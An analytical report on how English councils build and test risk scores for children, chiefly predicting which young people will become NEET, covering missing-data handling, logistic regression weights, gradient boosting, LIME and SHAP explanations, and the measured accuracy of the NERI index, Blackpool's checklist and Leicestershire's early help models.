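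I find the use of zeros for missing records the hardest part to defend. Zero suspensions is the best possible record and zero attendance is the worst, so the same rule can make one child look safer and another look more at risk. Average attendance four years earlier was 61.5% among children who got "some action" and 56% among the rest, while attendance in English schools is normally above 90%. The most likely explanation is that many of these children were too young for school four years earlier and the averages include their zeros.

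The gaps also seem to have affected which inputs the models used. Lima Neto and colleagues applied LIME, a method that estimates which inputs mattered most to a prediction, and found that their early help model relied more on columns with fewer missing values. For example, it relied more on NEET status in "year 4", with 0.1% missing, than on more recent NEET columns, with 2.3% and 3.9% missing. If "year 4" means four years earlier, as it does for attendance, hardly anyone in the data could have been NEET then, because they were all 14 or younger. The model may have been responding to how the researchers coded the column rather than to anything about the child.

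NERI's treatment of primary school tests is a better example to copy. Addario and colleagues kept pupils without a reading result and grouped them by why it was missing. Of those with no valid result, 31% later had a long NEET spell, compared with 11% of those whose school had not provided results. Putting both groups in a single "missing" category would have hidden that difference, and scoring them zero would have classed them all as very poor readers.

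### Old records and new pupils

NERI's pupils were in Year 11 in 2010/11 or 2011/12, and 7% of them missed at least 10% of that year. In 2024/25, 27% of Year 11 pupils missed that much, according to *Risk factors for becoming NEET*.

The official threshold for persistent absence fell in between, from 20% of sessions to 15% in 2011 and to the present 10% in 2015. Addario and colleagues say they used 10% throughout, which would make the two figures comparable. There is some reason to doubt this, because fewer than 1% of pupils in their data are recorded as absent for 10% of Year 6, which is very low. If some of the old data used a higher threshold, the real rise was smaller, and NERI's estimate of the effect of absence is based on pupils who missed much more than 10% of sessions.

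Persistent absence in Year 11 adds about six points on NERI's scale of 0 to 100. Even if the definitions match, more than one in four recent pupils would get those points, up from one in 14.

It is uncertain whether the newly absent pupils are at higher risk. In the older data, 7% of Year 11 pupils were persistently absent, and 41% of them later had a 12-month NEET spell, compared with 10% of other pupils. If both rates still held with 27% of pupils persistently absent, the overall rate would rise from 12% to about 18%. That could happen, since NEET rates have been rising. But it seems at least as likely that many of the newly absent pupils are more typical teenagers, with better prospects than the earlier 7%. The index would then overestimate their risk, and absence would be less useful for distinguishing pupils who need help from those who don't. Pupils who were in Year 11 in 2024/25 will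 not all have turned 24 until 2033, so nobody can check this directly yet.

Special needs records have also changed. NERI's categories include "statements", which education, health and care plans have since replaced, so a council has to decide which current pupils belong in which old category. In *Risk factors for becoming NEET*, 3% of the sample had a plan in 2015, compared with 5.3% of pupils in recent official figures. The rise may partly reflect greater need and partly more families seeking and getting a plan. A pupil who has one today may have milder difficulties than the pupils whose outcomes were used to set the weight.

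### Adding case notes

School and benefit records describe a family in only a few columns, so some researchers have tried adding what social workers write. Moon and colleagues tested this on their 277 American families, all working with a team that tries to reunite children with their birth parents. More than 80% of the cases ended in reunion, and the models had to identify the rest.

Some of the models used scores from two standard questionnaires, one that parents fill in about their attitudes and one that caseworkers fill in about the family. Others used the mix of topics in each family's notes. Software grouped words that tended to appear together into 19 topics, such as voicemails to parents or transport to visits.

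The best questionnaire model was right in 86.4% of cases, but it identified only 16.7% of the families who were not reunited. The best notes model identified 35.7% of them, but it also wrongly predicted separation for 23% of the families who were reunited. No model that combined both sources identified more than 9.1% of the families who were not reunited.

These percentages come from very small groups. The published rates imply that the questionnaire model found one family out of six and the notes model five out of 14, which is too few to show that notes are better. The notes model also had the advantage of notes from the whole case, which caseworkers use to justify their final recommendation, whereas a council would want a prediction much earlier. The result was weak even with this advantage, which is discouraging. However, Moon and colleagues cite work by Field and others suggesting that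 adding text to administrative data may reduce racial disparities in predictions of which children will be removed from home.

Sorting words into topics is also crude because it ignores word order, and a note that a father has stopped drinking can look much like a note that he has started. A current language model could tell the two apart and might get more out of the same notes. But many councils now use Magic Notes, an AI tool that drafts notes, so a model trained on notes that social workers typed themselves would increasingly be applied to text drafted by software.

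Lima Neto and colleagues suggest a simpler arrangement for Leicestershire, in which triage staff would read the referral notes themselves and see the model's output alongside them.

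## Turning records into a risk score

Once a council has its records, someone has to decide how much each one counts towards a child's score. The easiest choice is to count them all equally.

### Counting indicators

Blackpool's 15 indicators cover education, special needs, child protection, health and crime. The highest possible total is 14, because a pupil cannot have both an education, health and care plan and the lower level of special needs support. Addario and colleagues list the bands as zero for no risk, one to three for low, four to six for medium, and seven or more for high.

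Giving risk factors equal points can rank pupils in the wrong order. In Blackpool, poor physical health and contact with the youth offending team each score one point, but the National Centre for Social Research (NatCen) found in earlier survey work that poor physical health, especially a physical disability, had about twice as much influence on becoming NEET.

Overlapping indicators make this worse. Suppose a school suspends a pupil and later excludes them permanently, and the pupil misses a few weeks before starting at a pupil referral unit, which teaches excluded children. This single chain of events scores four points and puts the pupil in the medium band. A pupil with severe learning difficulties and poor health might score only two and count as low risk, although most young people with such difficulties later have a long NEET spell. The checklist also leaves out exam results and family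 income, both of which were strong predictors when NatCen fitted weights to data.

Blackpool could not set weights or test its bands because, as Addario and colleagues explain, councils lack the statutory authority to fully monitor what many young people do after 16. In NatCen's survey work, the share of young people who were NEET rose steadily with the number of risk factors. That is a good reason to count them, but there was no jump that would justify a cut-off at seven or any other number.

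Analysts can test a count-based score where outcomes have been recorded. Essex County Council's *Empowering early intervention* (2025) describes a tool that scores pupils against 15 categories. The council's analysts compared past scores with the number and percentage of young people who were not in education, employment or training (NEET).

### The national tool

In 2025, the Department for Education added a tool to NCCIS, the councils' tracking system. According to the department's *Identify and support young people at risk of being NEET* (2025), the tool draws on the National Pupil Database every January and August for information on Year 10 and 11 pupils, including free school meals, absences, exclusions, and care and child in need status. It combines this information with risk factors that councils have already entered in NCCIS.

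In councils' own entries at the end of 2022, the share of young people recorded as having a vulnerable characteristic varied from council to council, from 0% to 10%. Two pupils with the same problems could therefore get different scores because staff in one pupil's area enter more information.

It is less clear how the tool weights its inputs. Addario and colleagues say the approach gives every factor equal weight. In 2025 the department told councils they could weight factors in their own versions. Its guide for schools and colleges, *Using a risk of NEET indicator (RONI) approach* (2026), does not list the national tool's indicators or weights, so a school that receives a score cannot use the guide to work out why one pupil ranks above another.

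The department published that guide in July 2026, when the tool was already available to every council. The department now encourages schools to run their own assessments from Year 7, for example before pupils choose their GCSE subjects. Schools can use a separate tool called OnTrack+, so a pupil may have two scores based on different information. The department wants schools and councils to share their assessments and agree which pupils are most at risk.

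Factors chosen without testing may also include some that are linked to lower risk. The department's 2025 list of main risk factors includes English as an additional language. So does a RONI tool for Years 8 to 11 described by Cedefop, the European Union's vocational training agency. But among the pupils in NatCen's index, NERI, 10% of those whose first language was not English had a long NEET spell, compared with 13% of the rest. The indicator groups a refugee who arrived last month with a fluent bilingual pupil who was born here. A council worried about new arrivals would do better to record them separately.

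### Fitting weights to outcomes

Logistic regression, the method behind NERI, estimates the weights from past pupils whose outcomes are known. It works with odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A 20% risk is odds of 0.2 divided by 0.8, or 0.25. The model adds up weights on the scale of log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, because any total on that scale converts back to a probability between 0 and 1:

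log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *u*

Here *p* is the pupil's probability of a 12-month NEET spell, and *a* is the starting level for a pupil with none of the risk factors. Each *x* is 1 if the pupil has a particular factor and 0 if not, and each *w* is that factor's weight. The last term, *u*, adjusts for the local authority where the pupil lived in Year 11. Software searches for the values that make the recorded outcomes of all 1.09 million pupils as likely as possible.

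In the Year 11 model, *a* is −3.40, which corresponds to a risk of about 3%. Having been in care adds 1.06, for a total of −2.34 and a risk of about 9%. The odds ratio for care is the mathematical constant *e* raised to the power of 1.06, which is about 2.9. For a pupil who starts at a 50% risk, the same 1.06 raises the risk to 74%, about 1.5 times the starting risk. An odds ratio of 2.9 therefore means nearly three times the *odds*, but it means nearly three times the risk only when the starting risk is small.

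Odds ratios are easy to misread as ratios of probabilities. Youth Futures Foundation's summary of the index by Addario and colleagues says young people with no GCSEs were "over five times more likely" to have a NEET period than those with five or more good grades. That figure comes from an odds ratio of 5.3, adjusted for the other factors. In the raw data, 73% of pupils with no passes had a long NEET spell, about 18 times the 4% among those who got five good grades including English and maths.

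These are some of the Year 11 weights. The last column converts the log-odds into points on the index's scale of 0 to 100.

| Factor | Compared with | Odds ratio | Log-odds | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No GCSE passes | Five or more at A*–C, including English and maths | 5.3 | 1.68 | 16 |
| In care at any time since Year 6 | Never in care | 2.9 | 1.06 | 10 |
| Free school meals for three or more years | Never eligible | 2.2 | 0.80 | 8 |
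| Autism | No special needs | 2.2 | 0.77 | 8 |
| Persistent absence in Year 11 | Not persistently absent | 1.8 | 0.60 | 6 |
| Suspension in Year 11 | No suspension that year | 1.2 | 0.21 | 2 |
| Suspension in Year 7 | No suspension that year | 0.9 | −0.08 | −1 |
| First language not English | First language English | 0.6 | −0.48 | −5 |

The figure for GCSEs understates their effect on the score. The model has separate terms for not getting at least a C in English (odds ratio 1.4) and in maths (1.5), and both always apply to a pupil with no passes. Multiplying the three odds ratios gives 11 times the odds of a pupil in the comparison group, or 23 points instead of 16.

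A simple count can also rank two pupils in the opposite order to the weights. Moderate learning difficulties, school-level support and a Year 11 suspension together add 0.57 to one pupil's log-odds, while having been in care adds 1.06 for a pupil with no other risk factors. Blackpool's checklist would give the first pupil two points and the second pupil one point.

### Why the weights are not causal effects

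Most young people have at least three overlapping risk factors, so *Risk factors for becoming NEET* analyses all of its factors together in one model. In NERI's data, 30% of pupils suspended in Year 11 had a long NEET spell, compared with 11% of other pupils, an odds ratio of about 3.5. Because suspension overlaps with other risk factors, the ratio falls to 1.2 once the model allows for absence, grades, care and the other factors.

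Suspended pupils may differ from their classmates in ways the data do not record, such as mental health or trouble at home. If so, the 1.2 includes the effect of those problems, which would remain if a school stopped suspending pupils. The 1.2 therefore does not show that suspension itself raises a pupil's odds by 20%.

The figure could also be too low. If a suspension makes a pupil miss lessons and fail an exam, some of the suspension's harm comes through the exam result. Because the model adjusts for that result, its estimate of the suspension's effect leaves out this harm, which a headteacher would want to know about.

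In the model, a suspension in Year 7 is associated with 7% lower odds of a long NEET spell. The comparison is between pupils with the same later absences, suspensions and grades, so it involves pupils who were suspended at 11 but then did no worse than their classmates. They may have recovered well, or the small difference may have some other cause. The weight can be used for prediction, but schools can't use it to decide whether to suspend a pupil.

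A council may also have good reasons not to use the most predictive weights. Cornwall Council's *Development of a Risk of NEET Indicator (RONI) model* found that very low attendance, frequent suspensions and being in care were such strong predictors that they could obscure other needs. The developers recommended also looking at a second version that relies less on attendance, to avoid missing pupils with special needs. That version might rank pupils less accurately, but a list made up mostly of persistent absentees would add little to what schools already know from their registers. One area's weights may also not suit another. Cornwall found that some measures of poverty added little, whereas free school meals carry a large weight in NERI.

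### The local authority term

Addario and colleagues allowed the risk to differ between 150 local authorities after accounting for their pupils' characteristics. Differences between authorities made up 3.4% of the variation in the outcome before they added any risk factors, and 1.7% in the Year 11 model. They also tried a term for each school but dropped it because they could not identify the schools or take school-level results out of the secure research system, and because other research suggests that school effects quickly stop being useful for prediction.

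The share is only 1.7%, but the extremes are far apart. The Year 11 adjustment runs from −0.52 in Wokingham to +0.52 in County Durham. A pupil with no risk factors would have a risk of about 2% in Wokingham and about 5% in County Durham. The gap between them adds 10 points on the index, as much as having been in care.

Blackpool's adjustment is only 0.08. Its rate of long NEET spells was 16.6%, compared with 12% nationally, but most of that gap is due to the characteristics of its pupils.

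The term does not change the ranking of pupils within one council, because they all get the same adjustment. It matters if a government department uses the scores to share out money between areas, or if all councils use the same cut-off. With a shared cut-off, a pupil in County Durham could qualify for a mentor when a pupil with an identical record in Wokingham did not. That is reasonable if County Durham's job market is still worse, but the adjustments are based on people who left school in 2011 and 2012 and may be out of date.

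### From log-odds to a score out of 100

To get a pupil's score, a council adds up the weights for the factors the pupil has, adds the local authority term, and rescales the total:

score = (total − minimum) / (maximum − minimum) × 100

The starting level *a* is left out because it is the same for everyone. In principle, the minimum is the total for a pupil with no risk factors in the lowest-risk authority, and the maximum is the total for a pupil with every high-risk characteristic in the highest-risk authority.

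Addario and colleagues give the example of a Year 11 pupil who has been in care and was persistently absent in Year 6. Their calculation leaves out the local authority. The weights for the other two factors are 1.06 and 0.19, which add up to 1.25. With a minimum of −1.14 and a maximum of 8.58, this total is 2.39 above the minimum on a range of 9.72, so the score is 24.6 out of 100. However, the table that councils are meant to use gives a Year 11 range of −1.54 to 8.71, which makes the score 27.2.

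A longer example in the same report has a similar error. It lists Blackpool's adjustment of 0.08 but leaves it out of the total of 2.99, so the score is given as 44 instead of 45. It also has no entries for GCSE English and maths, although the pupil has low grades. If the pupil got below a C in both, the score would be 52. These errors don't affect the underlying model, but a council that writes its own software from the report needs correct examples to test it against.

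The pupil in the first example has a risk of about 10%, not 25% or 27%. Addario and colleagues chose a score over a probability because they did not want to suggest more precision than the model has. It lacks important information and was built on data from pupils who left school before the pandemic. Their concern is fair, but some staff will probably read a number out of 100 as a percentage.

They also suggest three risk bands. Scores below 30 are low risk, because pupils in each ten-point range below 30 were less likely than average to have a long NEET spell. Scores of 60 or more are high risk, which covers about 2% of pupils. They describe the line at 60 as a practical choice, not a natural break in the data. Like Blackpool's seven, it is a judgement, but they could see what had happened to the pupils on each side of it.

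### How the weights change with age

The odds ratios for the same facts change between NERI's yearly models:

| Factor | Year 6 model | Year 10 model | Year 11 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent absence in Year 6 | 2.35 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| Suspension in Year 6 | 1.69 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Ever in care | 3.96 | 3.15 | 2.89 |
| Below expected standard in maths at end of primary school | 2.04 | 1.89 | 1.20 |
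| Below expected standard in reading at end of primary school | 1.45 | 1.25 | 0.97 |

Old absences and suspensions count for less once the model includes newer ones. A suspension in Year 6 is a warning sign when it is the latest information, but by Year 10 it adds nothing to the prediction beyond the pupil's more recent record. This fits what Blackpool staff said about old suspensions.

Primary school results keep most of their weight until Year 11, when GCSE results replace them. Reading at 11 still matters, but poor readers tend to get worse GCSE grades, so the grades already contain most of what the reading result could add.

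GCSE results come out in August, after Year 11 has ended, so a council that wants to help pupils while they are still at school cannot use the full Year 11 model. It has to use the Year 10 model or substitute predicted grades, which nobody has tested with these weights.

Scores from different years are not comparable, because each model has its own starting level, minimum and maximum. The published figures imply that a score of 40 is a risk of about 42% in Year 6 and about 30% in Year 11. If a pupil's score stayed at 40 from Year 6 to Year 11, a caseworker might think nothing had changed, although the estimated risk had fallen by more than a quarter.

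### Decision trees and gradient boosting

In a weighted sum, each factor adds a fixed amount to the log-odds whatever else is true of the pupil, which is sometimes wrong. Suppose the risk is 5% for pupils with neither of two problems, 10% for pupils with either one, and 60% for pupils with both. A weighted sum that fits the first three groups would predict 19% for the fourth. A developer can fix this by adding a weight for the combination, but only if they think to look for it.

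Decision trees find combinations of factors automatically. The algorithm tries many ways of dividing past pupils in two, such as above and below 15% absence, and keeps the division that best separates those who had the outcome from those who did not. It then divides each group again, perhaps by care history in one and by maths results in the other. The prediction for a new pupil is the average outcome among past pupils in the same final group. This method also finds cut-offs from the data instead of relying on a fixed one, such as NERI's 10% line for absence.

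A single large tree is unreliable, because its smallest groups may contain only a few pupils and a slightly different sample could produce different divisions. Gradient boosting combines many small trees instead:

1. Give every pupil the same starting prediction, such as the overall rate of 12%.
2. Calculate each pupil's error, which is +0.88 for someone who had the outcome and −0.12 for someone who did not.
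3. Build a small tree that groups pupils with similar errors.
4. Move each group's predictions a small step in the direction that reduces its error.
5. Recalculate the errors and repeat, often hundreds of times.

In symbols, *F*ₘ(*x*) = *F*ₘ₋₁(*x*) + *η* *h*ₘ(*x*), where *F* is the running prediction in log-odds, *h*ₘ is the newest tree and *η* is the step size, often 0.1 or less. Developers usually stop adding trees when predictions no longer improve for pupils left out of the training data, because later trees would increasingly fit chance patterns in the records.

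Many boosting programs can also handle missing values by sending the affected records down whichever branch fits the training data best. This avoids filling the gaps with zeros, as Lima Neto and colleagues did in Leicestershire, but the model may then base its predictions on whose records are incomplete.

It is uncertain how much boosting would improve a NEET score. NatCen's earlier survey research found that the combined effect of several risk factors was close to the sum of their separate effects. If that also holds for school records, a weighted sum would predict almost as well as a boosted model. But the survey looked at broad factors, and a boosted model might find more in detailed histories, such as attendance that collapses within one term. Addario and colleagues fitted only regression models, so their results do not show whether boosting would predict better.

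Boosting makes the score much harder to explain. In NERI, persistent absence in Year 11 adds six points for every pupil, and a caseworker with the table of weights can check the total by hand. In a boosted model, absence might appear in a hundred trees and raise one pupil's score a lot while hardly changing another's. Developers can limit this problem by allowing each tree only one division, so that the effects of the inputs simply add up, but the model can then no longer capture combinations of inputs. They can also require that an extra suspension never lowers a score, which would rule out results like NERI's for Year 7.

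### Explaining a single prediction

When a model is too complicated to read directly, developers can use LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) to approximate how it scores records similar to one child's. The software makes thousands of altered copies of the child's record, changing the absence figure in one and the care history in another, and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving more importance to the copies most like the real child. For a pupil with a predicted risk of 40%, the output might show that absence raised the prediction by nine percentage points and good maths results lowered it by five.

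Those figures describe how the model behaves for records similar to that pupil's. They do not show that absence will cause the pupil to become NEET, or that better attendance would cut the risk by nine points. They also do not show whether 40% is right, because LIME can explain a bad prediction just as neatly as a good one.

The approximation can also be poor. Some altered copies describe children who could not exist, such as a ten-year-old who is NEET or a pupil with an education, health and care plan but no special needs, and the model's output for them may be meaningless. Because the copies are random, two runs can give different explanations for the same child. The results depend too on how close a copy has to be to count as similar, and there is often no obvious right choice.

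SHAP, a widely used alternative, gives each input a share of the difference between the child's prediction and the average prediction, and the shares add up exactly to that difference. It still explains only how the model behaves. If two inputs usually occur together, such as low income and living in a deprived area, their shares depend partly on which version of SHAP the developer chose.

Both methods are probably more useful for finding faults than for explaining decisions to families. If a developer sees that Leicestershire's early help model relies on NEET status, apparently from when the children were 14 or younger, they can check how that column was coded. A parent told that "NEET status in year 4" had raised their child's score could not tell that something had gone wrong.

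## How accurate the tested models are

Researchers test a risk score by comparing it with what later happened to the children. They have published detailed results for three English projects: the models Clayton and colleagues built to predict which social care cases would escalate, Leicestershire's early help models, and NERI, the index of NEET risk. The three projects predict very different outcomes, and their accuracy ranges from close to guessing to moderately good.

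### Predicting which cases will escalate

Clayton and colleagues published their results in September 2020 for What Works for Children's Social Care, a research centre. Practitioners in each of the four councils chose two outcomes to predict. One was whether a child would come back to the council's attention within 12 months of staff closing their case with no further action, and then go on a protection plan or into care. Another was whether a child would be referred to statutory services within a year of their family successfully finishing early help.

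The councils supplied three to seven years of data, according to Community Care's *‘No evidence’ machine learning works well in children’s social care, study finds*. The researchers built different versions of the models to test whether text from social workers' reports helped, and how well a model did when trained only on older cases, as it would be in real use.

Seven of the eight outcomes happened in only 2% to 7% of cases, and the eighth in 17%. Because the outcomes were so rare, the researchers preferred a measure called average precision to the AUC. To calculate it, sort the cases from the highest score to the lowest and work down the list. At each case that did escalate, stop and work out the precision so far, which is the share of cases up to that point that escalated. Average precision is the mean of those figures. If *n* cases escalated, and the *i*-th of them is at position *k*ᵢ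 in the list:

average precision = (1/*n*) × (1/*k*₁ + 2/*k*₂ + … + *n*/*k*ₙ)

Suppose a model ranks 100 cases by risk, and the only two that escalate are ranked 5th and 10th. Precision is 1/5 at the first of these and 2/10 at the second, so the average precision is 0.20. The AUC is 0.94, because each of the two cases outranks more than 90% of the 98 that did not escalate. Average precision is closer to what a social worker working down the list would experience, since eight of the first ten files would be false alarms. In a long list, a random order gives an average precision close to the base rate, whereas its AUC is 0.5 however rare the outcome is.

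Before starting, the researchers set an average precision above 0.65 as the threshold for success, though they would have wanted a higher score before putting a model into practice. None of the 24 models met the 0.65 threshold. Ten had an AUC above 0.65, but Clayton and colleagues call this an "easy win" because it mostly reflects how many low-risk cases the models correctly identified.

A model that falls well short of 0.65 can still be useful, because it may do several times better than guessing. A random order would score between about 0.02 and 0.07 for most of these outcomes. The error rates are more informative. Community Care reports that, on average, the models missed four out of five children at risk and six in ten of their flags were wrong.

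Among 1,000 hypothetical cases, of which 50 escalate, a model with those error rates would flag 25. Ten of these would escalate and 15 would not, and the model would miss the other 40 cases that escalated. A flagged case would have a 40% chance of escalating, eight times the average. An unflagged case would have a 4.1% chance, compared with 5% for all cases. A flag would therefore be worth following up, but the lack of one would be almost no evidence that a case won't escalate. Clayton and colleagues worried that a low score might discourage a social worker from looking further into a valid concern.

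Rights for Children's *Bad decisions*, a page campaigning against such systems, gets these figures wrong. It states that the best model wrongly flagged three in five of the children who were not considered to need help. In the invented example, that would be 570 of the 950 children whose cases did not escalate, but the correct number is 15. The page applies the share of *flags* that were wrong to all the children without the outcome. It also attributes the figures to a separate American study.

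Adding text from social workers' reports improved some models and made others worse. Michael Sanders, who co-wrote the study, told Community Care that this surprised him, because text had helped quite a lot in his earlier work with a single borough. He thought text was especially likely to change over time, because staff leave and councils adopt new systems and ways of working.

The result on text is probably the study's most outdated finding, because current language models analyse case notes far better than the methods available in 2020. Better analysis would not help if the notes left out whatever later caused the case to escalate. It would also only partly solve the problem Sanders describes, because any model that learns from case notes is affected when staff change what they choose to write down.

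More cases might have improved just over half of the models, although adding older ones was unlikely to help. A very large council, or several that pooled their records, might therefore get better results. The Association of Directors of Children's Services (ADCS) responded that the study had not tried to establish whether such models could ever work. That is true, and the researchers say so. But they used good methods on real records from four areas, so a council that expects to do better should be able to explain why.

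### Reproducing triage decisions in Leicestershire

Lima Neto and colleagues predicted much more common outcomes, which made their task easier in one respect. They developed their models on 10,052 of Leicestershire's records and tested them on the other 4,308. They compared 14 methods, from simple regression to several kinds of boosting. A single model that chose between the three triage results did not perform well enough, so they built a separate model for each result.

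The last column of the table below is recall multiplied by the share of children with the outcome, divided by precision. Their results do not include it.

| Triage result | Children with this result | AUC | Recall | Precision | Children flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early help support | 33% | 0.63 | 83% | 38% | 72% |
| Some action | 57% | 0.60 | 81% | 61% | 75% |
| No action | 10% | 0.56 | 63% | 12% | 54% |

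The early help model flags 72% of all the children, including 83% of those who got early help. Lima Neto and colleagues describe this recall as relatively high, but if staff picked 72% of the children at random, they would find 72% of those who got early help, and 33% of their picks would be right. The model's recall is 11 percentage points higher than that, and its precision is five points higher.

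In the test data, the model raised about 3,100 flags, of which about 1,900 were wrong. About 1,200 children had no flag, but one in five of them had received early help support. A triage team that used the model to decide which files to skip would avoid about a quarter of the reading but miss roughly 240 of the 1,400 children whom staff had chosen to support.

The model for "some action" is no better, with a precision of 61%, only four points above random selection. In one passage the researchers give this precision as 31%, which must be a slip because it contradicts their own results and would make the model far worse than chance. They acknowledge that none of their models did well at predicting "no action".

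The early help model flags so many children because of where the researchers set the threshold. They tested two cut-offs for their logistic regression by repeatedly training on part of the development data and checking the rest:

| Cut-off | Recall | Precision | Children flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 50% | 11% |
| 25% | 82% | 38% | 72% |

At the higher cut-off, the model flagged a small group of children, half of whom got early help. Lowering the cut-off flagged another 62% of the children, and about 36% of these got early help, hardly more than the 33% of all the children who did. So the model could identify the children most likely to get early help to some extent, but it could barely distinguish between the rest.

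The researchers chose the 25% cut-off because it gave the best balance of precision and recall. The F1 score, a common measure of that balance, is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and at this cut-off it is 0.52. Flagging every child would score 0.50, because recall would be 100% and precision 33%. When a third of children have the outcome, F1 favours flagging nearly everyone. A council with capacity for one child in ten would do better to choose the cut-off that flags that many and then check how many of the flags are correct.

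The choice of method made little difference. Gradient boosting reached a recall of 81% and a precision of 38% at its own lowered cut-off, almost the same as logistic regression. The limits on accuracy seem to come from the data. The study covered only children whom staff had assessed for early help, who are harder to tell apart than children in general, and the inputs were mostly about education. Staff doing triage could read in the referral notes, for example, that a mother had just left a violent partner, but the model had no access to these notes. It also had to reproduce decisions that may have depended on which services had space that month.

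Lima Neto and colleagues do not think councils would yet be justified in letting AI drive referrals or decide who gets a service. Their results support even more caution about the early help model, because it flags 72% of children, which gives a triage worker very little information. The share of children missed also differed between groups, most clearly by age.

### Ranking pupils by NEET risk

NERI is the most accurate of the three, with an AUC of 0.83 for its Year 11 model. The AUC rises steadily from the Year 6 model, passes 0.80 in Year 10 and jumps again when GCSE results become available.

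Addario and colleagues also counted the errors if the Year 11 model predicts a long NEET spell for every pupil whose estimated probability is above 50%:

| | Later had a 12-month NEET spell | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted NEET | 33,213 | 18,808 |
| Not predicted NEET | 100,934 | 937,600 |

The full model's precision is 64%, which is high for this field, but its recall is only 25%. Its overall accuracy is 89%, compared with 88% for a model that predicted no NEET spells at all. The difference is 14,405 pupils out of more than a million.

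A 50% cut-off suits the index badly, and Addario and colleagues object to using it as a test. A pupil with a 30% risk counts as "not predicted NEET", although that is two and a half times the average. They designed the index to show whose risk is raised, and they do not want anyone to use it for yes-or-no predictions. The NEET rates they report for each ten-point band of the score allow a rough calculation of what happens at other cut-offs:

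| Lowest score flagged | Pupils flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2% | 71% | 13% |
| 50 | 5% | 60% | 28% |
| 40 | 11% | 46% | 48% |
| 30 | 24% | 31% | 70% |
| 20 | 45% | 20% | 86% |

These figures are reasonable evidence that the ranking is useful. If a council can offer mentoring to about one pupil in nine, choosing those with scores of 40 or more would reach nearly half of the pupils who later have a long NEET spell, compared with 11% if it chose the same number at random. The improvement over chance is far larger than in Leicestershire.

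A ranking still needs a cut-off. If a council has 50 mentoring places, the cut-off is where the places run out, even if nobody writes it down, and pupils below it get no mentor. The error counts at that point show how many errors the council is accepting.

Under the proposed risk bands, pupils scoring below 30 count as low risk. Only 4.5% of them had a long NEET spell, but because the band contains three-quarters of all pupils, that is about 39,000 young people. Of all those who later had a long NEET spell, roughly three in ten had scored as low risk, only about one in eight as high risk, and the rest as medium risk. These shares are approximate because the bands contain about 35,000 more pupils than the model did, close to the number the researchers removed because of missing information, and imply fewer NEET young people than the main results do.

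Staff should therefore not assume that a pupil rated low risk will be fine. Addario and colleagues likewise advise that a low score should not count as conclusive evidence against helping a pupil whom a practitioner is worried about. Staff cannot efficiently find the 39,000 from the index, because they are scattered among 860,000 pupils with similar scores, so somebody who knows them would have to notice that something is wrong.

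It is also worth asking how much of NERI's accuracy comes from its 23 risk factors and how much from exam results alone. The published NEET rates by GCSE grade make it possible to test a very simple rule, which flags every pupil with fewer than five passes:

| Method | Pupils flagged | Correct flags | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than five GCSE passes | 50,358 | about 29,400 | 58% | 22% |
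| NERI, probability above 50% | 52,021 | 33,213 | 64% | 25% |

A school could apply the first rule on results day without any software, and the index does only slightly better. The index's advantage grows when a council wants to reach more pupils. To find half of those who later had a long NEET spell, the exam rule would have to cover everyone without five grades at C or above, which is 18% of pupils. The index finds nearly as many by flagging 11%. Sorting pupils by GCSE category alone would give an AUC of about 0.77, compared with 0.83 for the full model.

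This comparison is a slightly unfair test of NERI, which is mainly meant to find pupils before they take their GCSEs. The models for earlier school years matter more for that purpose, but the researchers published error counts only for Year 11. Councils could better judge the value of predicting early if an equivalent table for Year 8 compared the model with a simple rule based on absence and primary school maths.

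### Testing on later pupils

Addario and colleagues counted these errors among the same pupils whose records they had used to set the weights. That can make a model look more accurate than it is, because the weights may partly fit chance patterns that won't recur. A developer can check for this by testing the model on records kept out of the training data, as Leicestershire's researchers did.

NERI has only about 40 weights, plus the adjustments for 150 local authorities, and was fitted to more than a million pupils, so it has little room to fit chance patterns. Its AUC would probably be almost the same for other pupils from the same years. The greater danger is that the relationships it learned have changed since those pupils left school in 2011 and 2012. Testing it on a random sample held back from the same data would not reveal this, because those pupils went through the same schools and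 exams and entered the same job market.

A proper test would follow the order in which a council uses the model:

1. Fit the weights to pupils from earlier years.
2. Fix the weights, the formula and the cut-offs.
3. Score pupils from later years, using only information that would have been available at the time.
4. Wait for the outcomes and count the errors.

The NERI team had enough data for a modest out-of-sample test. They could have fitted the weights to the 548,297 pupils who were in Year 11 in 2010/11 and tested those weights on the 542,258 from the following year. A good result would have been only mildly reassuring, because so little changes in a year. The researchers say out-of-sample testing was not feasible within the project, and they recommend trying the index on a later cohort when the data become available.

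Researchers could test the existing scores on people who left school much more recently, using a shorter outcome such as a 12-month NEET spell before the age of 20, instead of waiting years for them to turn 24. This would not test NERI's exact prediction, but a ranking that failed on the shorter outcome would be unlikely to work well on the longer one.

The test should examine more than the AUC. Suppose absence has risen so much that 4% of pupils now score 60 or more, up from 2%, and only half of them go on to have a long NEET spell, down from 71%. The model might still rank pupils nearly as well as before, so the AUC would stay close to 0.83. But a council that had hired enough mentors for the top 2% would have twice as many pupils in the high-risk band as it had planned for.

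The Leicestershire test also has limits. Lima Neto and colleagues held back 30% of their records for testing, but they do not describe these as the most recent ones. Their data ran from April 2019 to August 2022, which included the pandemic school closures. Early help also serves whole families, but the researchers did not model family relationships. If siblings went through triage together, one might have been in the training data and the other in the test data, which would make the test easier than real use. This probably made little difference, since the models did little better than chance.

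### How predictable children's lives are

Weak results are usually attributed to the model having too little information. The Fragile Families Challenge tested this explanation on an unusually large scale. Its organisers gave researchers almost 13,000 pieces of information about each of more than 4,000 families, taken from an American study that had followed them since the birth of a child. The researchers had to predict six outcomes several years ahead, including the child's school grades and whether the family would be evicted, and 160 teams submitted predictions.

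Rights for Children quotes the organisers, Matthew Salganik and colleagues, who report that the best predictions were "only slightly better than those from a simple benchmark model". The benchmark was a regression with four variables.

Some of the limit on accuracy must come from events that happen after the prediction. For a nine-year-old, these might include a factory closing when they are 14, or meeting a teacher who persuades them to stay at school. No algorithm can find these events in the records. Other causes, such as a parent's drinking, exist at the time of the prediction, but nobody has recorded them.

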